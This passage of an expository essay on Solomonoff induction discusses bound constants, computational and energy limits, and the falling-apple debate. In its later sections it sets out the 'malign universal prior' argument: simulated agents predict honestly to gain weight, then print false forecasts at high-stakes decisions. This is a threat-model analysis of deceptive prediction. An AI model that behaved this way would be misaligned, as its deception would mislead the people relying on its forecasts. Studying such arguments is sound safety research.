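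The constant is much smaller if the rival acquired its knowledge by applying a short learning rule to data that M also sees. In the dialogue, an adult's hundred trillion synapses might take a petabyte to record, or 8 million billion bits. The theorem's bound on M's lag is that full petabyte if M has seen none of the adult's past data, but only the 600 million bits of the infant's innate wiring if M has seen everything the adult has seen since birth.

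The same calculation applies to language models. The 70-billion-parameter model in the compression experiments takes up about 140 gigabytes, so its constant could be as large as 1.1 trillion bits. The bound is much lower if M is first given the model's training data, *n* symbols long, and the training code takes one megabyte. One hypothesis in M's mixture predicts exactly as M does for those *n* symbols, then runs the training code on them and predicts with the resulting model. Because its predictions match M's throughout training, it keeps its initial weight. After training, M can lose at most about 8 million bits more than the model, plus the bits needed to specify *n* and a constant for the reference machine.

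Genewein and colleagues recommend a similar comparison. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, they would compare it with a network's architecture and training procedure. They would compare a trained model with an AIXI that has been given the same training data.

### Infinite computers and very large ones

Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021) reprinted the Arbital dialogue on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter called gjm disputed the analogy with chess. Shannon's perfect method needs an absurd but finite amount of calculation. Shannon also described a method that needs less calculation because it looks only a few moves ahead, and people could build a machine to run it. Even a machine like Babbage's could have beaten some beginners, which would have been enough to refute Poe. Somebody who doubts that machines can reason about the world can object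 that no possible technology could run Solomonoff's method, an objection Poe could not have made about chess.

gjm divides progress on a problem into stages, from having no idea, through methods that need infinite or merely enormous computers, to methods that run on real ones. Solomonoff achieved the first step, and in gjm's view each of the later steps may be as large.

Limiting the programs' length and running time makes the calculation finite but, as the earlier table of running times showed, still far too long. The energy required is another obstacle. Genewein and colleagues list Landauer's principle among the limits on any ASI. The principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If each step erases one bit, a single forecast from the mixture of 100-bit programs, with a million steps for each program, needs at least a terawatt-hour.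 With 200-bit programs, the forecast needs almost forty times the energy the Sun will give off in ten billion years.

Faster computers hardly change this. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which reflects better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years of such growth would multiply it by ten billion, but an exhaustive search could then cover programs only 33 bits (about four characters of text) longer.

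Participants in a related forum discussion disagreed about what follows from a method being best when computing power is unlimited. With enough computing power, exhaustive search matches or beats whatever another program achieves on a fixed computer, but it may still be the worse choice when both run on the same computer. Suppose method A has an error of 1/log₂X after X steps and method B has an error of 1/√X. After a million steps, B's error is 0.001 and A's is 0.05. A needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to get below 0.001. Given enough steps, A can beat any error that B reaches in a fixed number of steps, but B has the smaller error whenever both run for the same number of steps, if that number is at least a million.

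The critic added that even someone with a gigantic computer would want to use tricks that make reasoning efficient, such as simulating only the parts of a situation that matter for the prediction. These tricks look more like intelligence than running every program does. Another commenter, under the 2021 version, compared Solomonoff induction to sorting a list by trying every possible order. Twenty items have about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, while an ordinary sorting method needs fewer than 70 comparisons.

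The reply was that on a sufficiently large finite computer, a limited version of Solomonoff induction would give practically the same results as the full one. The example was a computer whose speed and memory are Graham's number, which is far too large to write out in ordinary notation. Such a computer could include our whole physical universe among its hypotheses and would not need tricks, unless it had to deal with other agents as large as itself. This is a fair answer about that computer, but it does not help anyone choose an algorithm for a computer that fits inside the universe.

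A commenter's more modest defence was that people already use an abridged Solomonoff inductor, the *On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*. Someone who looks up 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18, 29 there can find the rule and the next term, 47. But the encyclopedia works because mathematicians chose entries they found interesting, and a search through all short programs would not have the benefit of that selection.

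### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made his best-known claim about learning from little data in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In it, a civilisation of very intelligent people receives pictures from another universe at one bit per second, with ten years between pictures. Each picture contains about 4.2 million bits. After three of them, the physicists have a good theory of how objects in the other universe move. Yudkowsky then claims that in our own world, a Bayesian superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might not be the leading hypothesis, but it would be "under direct consideration".

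Under a prior like M, that wording means almost nothing, because every computable hypothesis already has some weight before the first frame arrives. The interesting question is how much weight general relativity would have after the third frame.

The story is right that one new bit can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. For a *k*-bit program to rise from its starting weight of 2⁻ᵏ to 1/2, M must therefore have lost at least *k* − 1 bits on the data. Defenders of the claim point out that the equations of general relativity probably fit into a kilobyte of code, or 8,000 bits. Three webcam frames contain 199 million bits, so the limit does not rule the claim out, even though a program that predicts the video must also describe the apple, the light and the camera.

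The frames must contain enough bits, and those bits must also count against the rival theories. Suppose that the shortest program that uses general relativity is 1,000 bits longer than the shortest one that uses Newton's laws, and that both give the three frames the same probability. General relativity then starts with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of its rival's weight, and the ratio is the same after the third frame. A rule that things on screen accelerate downwards at a constant rate may be shorter than either. Solomonoff's theorem gives the true theory no advantage here, because it limits only prediction errors, and all three theories predict the pixels equally well.

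In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal makes this objection concrete. Newton's theory implies that two falling apples attract each other, but no webcam could detect it. If the apples weigh 0.1 kilograms each and are half a metre apart, the force between them is under three trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons. titotal estimates that each apple would move by the width of an atom in ten seconds. This estimate is about ten times too small because it doesn't divide the force by the apple's mass, but the correct distance is still only 1.3 nanometres. If the picture shows an area a metre wide, one pixel covers about 400,000 times that distance.

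Over three frames at 60 frames a second, the contrast is even greater. An apple dropped at the first frame falls about 5 millimetres, or ten pixels, by the third, so its downward acceleration is visible. In the same time, the other apple's gravity moves it by roughly the diameter of a lead nucleus.

The camera shows objects falling together without approaching each other. To explain this with Newton's gravity, the observer has to suppose an object outside the picture some 10²⁵ times as massive as an apple. titotal lists theories that don't require such an object. The ground might repel or attract everything equally, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship is a slightly awkward example for titotal's case, since Einstein arrived at general relativity by taking seriously the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same. The example could lead a clever observer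 to think of general relativity, but it provides no evidence for that theory over Newton's. That evidence came from measurements such as the bending of starlight near the Sun by 1.75 arcseconds.

More video of the same kind would not help much, because each frame resembles the last. Once a hypothesis predicts the next frame with near certainty, seeing that frame rules out almost nothing. titotal also reveals that the apple and the blade of grass in the article's pictures were computer-generated with software that contains neither theory of gravity, so a mind that deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about their origin.

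titotal reads the original passage as claiming that the superintelligence would give these theories a high probability, which is stronger than what it literally says. Defenders also object that a real photograph contains far more than a moving object, including shadows, colours and the way light bends in the lens. Such details might distinguish between theories of light or matter, and nobody has calculated how much. They would have to depend on the difference between Einstein's gravity and Newton's to help with general relativity, and in a picture of an apple that difference is minute.

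Readers cited a program that had found laws of physics in experimental data as evidence for Yudkowsky's view. A comment under *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, apparently written by Yudkowsky, called the work "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". The programmers had told the program to look for conserved quantities in an experiment where they knew such quantities would be useful.

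All of this concerns M, which can compare every hypothesis. A real machine would first have to find the right hypothesis among the 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible one-kilobyte strings, and the results on pseudorandom sequences suggest that no efficient method can do this in general. The machine could use partial theories to decide where to look, as physicists did. titotal accepts that a machine might do this much faster than people, given the same experiments.

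### One costly mistake

A small total error does not guarantee safety, because log loss does not measure the harm a bad forecast does. Suppose a 1,000-bit program predicts some process perfectly, so that M's total log loss is at most 1,000 bits. M may still give the actual outcome a probability of only one in a million on up to 50 occasions, since each adds about 20 bits to the loss. The loss is the same whether such a forecast is about the weather for a picnic, where the harm is slight, or about whether a valve in a chemical plant is safe to open, where the harm could be enormous.

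Hutter's loss bounds account for the stakes, but they scale with the largest possible loss. For a 1,000-bit source on which a perfectly informed predictor would lose nothing, the bound on the expected loss from using M is 1,386 times that largest loss. This gives no protection against an accident that can happen only once, because a single accident falls well within the bound.

M's mistakes would be more worrying if they tended to occur where the stakes were highest. In a 2016 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that they might. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in more detail.

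### Agents inside the prior

M averages over all programs, and some short programs simulate whole universes. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Patterns in it can carry out any computation, so given enough space and time, agents with goals might evolve there. Such agents could work out that beings in other universes use the universal prior to make decisions. They could then try to influence those decisions by controlling what their own universe's program prints.

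Their best strategy would be to print exactly what the other universe's camera records, for years if necessary. This would keep their program's weight as high as that of any program that always prints the camera's record. When an important decision depended on the forecast, they would print something else, and the forecast would then reflect what they wanted people to believe.

Christiano argues that the program containing the agents could be shorter than the honest one, even though it has to simulate an extra universe, because the agents can save bits when specifying where the data come from. The honest program has to pick out that location from everywhere in our universe. The agents need only consider places where somebody is using the universal prior for an important decision, and there may be far fewer of those. The figures below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

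| What the program must specify | Honest program | Program with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Another universe, and where to read its output | – | 150 bits |
| The laws of our universe | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Which camera to predict | 300 bits | 50 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 600 bits |

Here the agents' program has 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the honest one, so M's predictions follow it almost completely. When the agents print a false bit, M gives the true one a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and loses 100 bits. This eliminates their program, but other programs with other agents may do the same at other decisions. Solomonoff's theorem holds throughout, and the honest program limits M's total loss to 700 bits, so at most seven deceptions of this size can happen.

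If the other universe and its output took 350 bits to specify, the agents' program would be 100 bits longer than the honest one and would have almost no influence. People on both sides of the debate accept that the conclusion depends on constants like these, which nobody knows how to calculate.

Critics also suggest that an honest program could make the same saving as the agents by including a rule limiting it to cameras whose forecasts matter to users of the universal prior. If this rule took 100 bits, the honest program in the example would need only 550 bits and would get more weight than the agents' program. Supporters of the argument doubt that the rule could be so short, because it would have to define both the prior and what makes a decision important. The agents' program doesn't have to include these definitions, because the agents can work them out.

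Another objection is that the agents would not know how their universe's program turns events into output. They could study the physics of their world, but the rule for reading the output is outside it. In the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano retold his argument as a story about our own civilisation discovering that it might be in the agents' position. Supporters say that the agents could try many channels at once or choose among them at random. Each extra possibility reduces the agents' weight, so the dispute again depends on the number of bits.

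*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a later forum post, asks how the agents could predict M at all, since they live inside a program and M is uncomputable. The argument therefore works only if using the prior takes more computational power than understanding it well enough to control it. One commenter replied that such gaps are common because the same problem usually has both fast and slow solutions. Simple cases give this reply some support. Anyone can work out that M assigns a high probability to a long run of zeros continuing, without being able to calculate that probability. It is much less clear whether the agents could do as well with something as complicated as a decision in another universe.

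A prior that penalizes running time would make the agents' task harder. Under the variant of the speed prior described earlier, a program that takes 10⁶⁰ steps loses the equivalent of 199 bits, which is more than the agents gained in the example. But the honest program also has to simulate a universe, so the agents' disadvantage depends on how much longer their program takes.

### What the ideal implies for real machines

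No computable predictor, including any superintelligence that runs on a computer, can beat M by more than a constant. If a superintelligence's program is a terabyte long, its total log loss can be at most 8 trillion bits below M's, apart from the constant for the reference machine, however much data it sees. On data where M never does better than guessing, the superintelligence will not do noticeably better than guessing in the long run either. This limits what intelligence can achieve, though the limit may be too distant to constrain any machine people build.

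The theorem does not limit prediction to the human level. Let H be the best human forecaster, and assume that a program could imitate H. A new predictor can put half its weight on H and half on the sequence that Putnam's construction builds against H. On any data, its total loss exceeds H's by at most one bit. On Putnam's sequence, it loses at most one bit in total, while H's loss grows forever. The new predictor can be improved in the same way, so there is no best computable predictor, human or artificial.

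This proof does not show that machines will surpass people at anything useful, because the improvement might be confined to a sequence nobody cares about. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, but they base this on the practical advantages of digital systems, which can run faster on better hardware, exchange experience with their copies at high speed and remember much of the internet. They suggest that current training methods could perhaps reach ASI without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle, but they call the arguments for this neither complete nor conclusive. The limits they list, from the speed of light to the time real experiments take, do not settle whether an ASI could do a particular thing, such as curing ageing.
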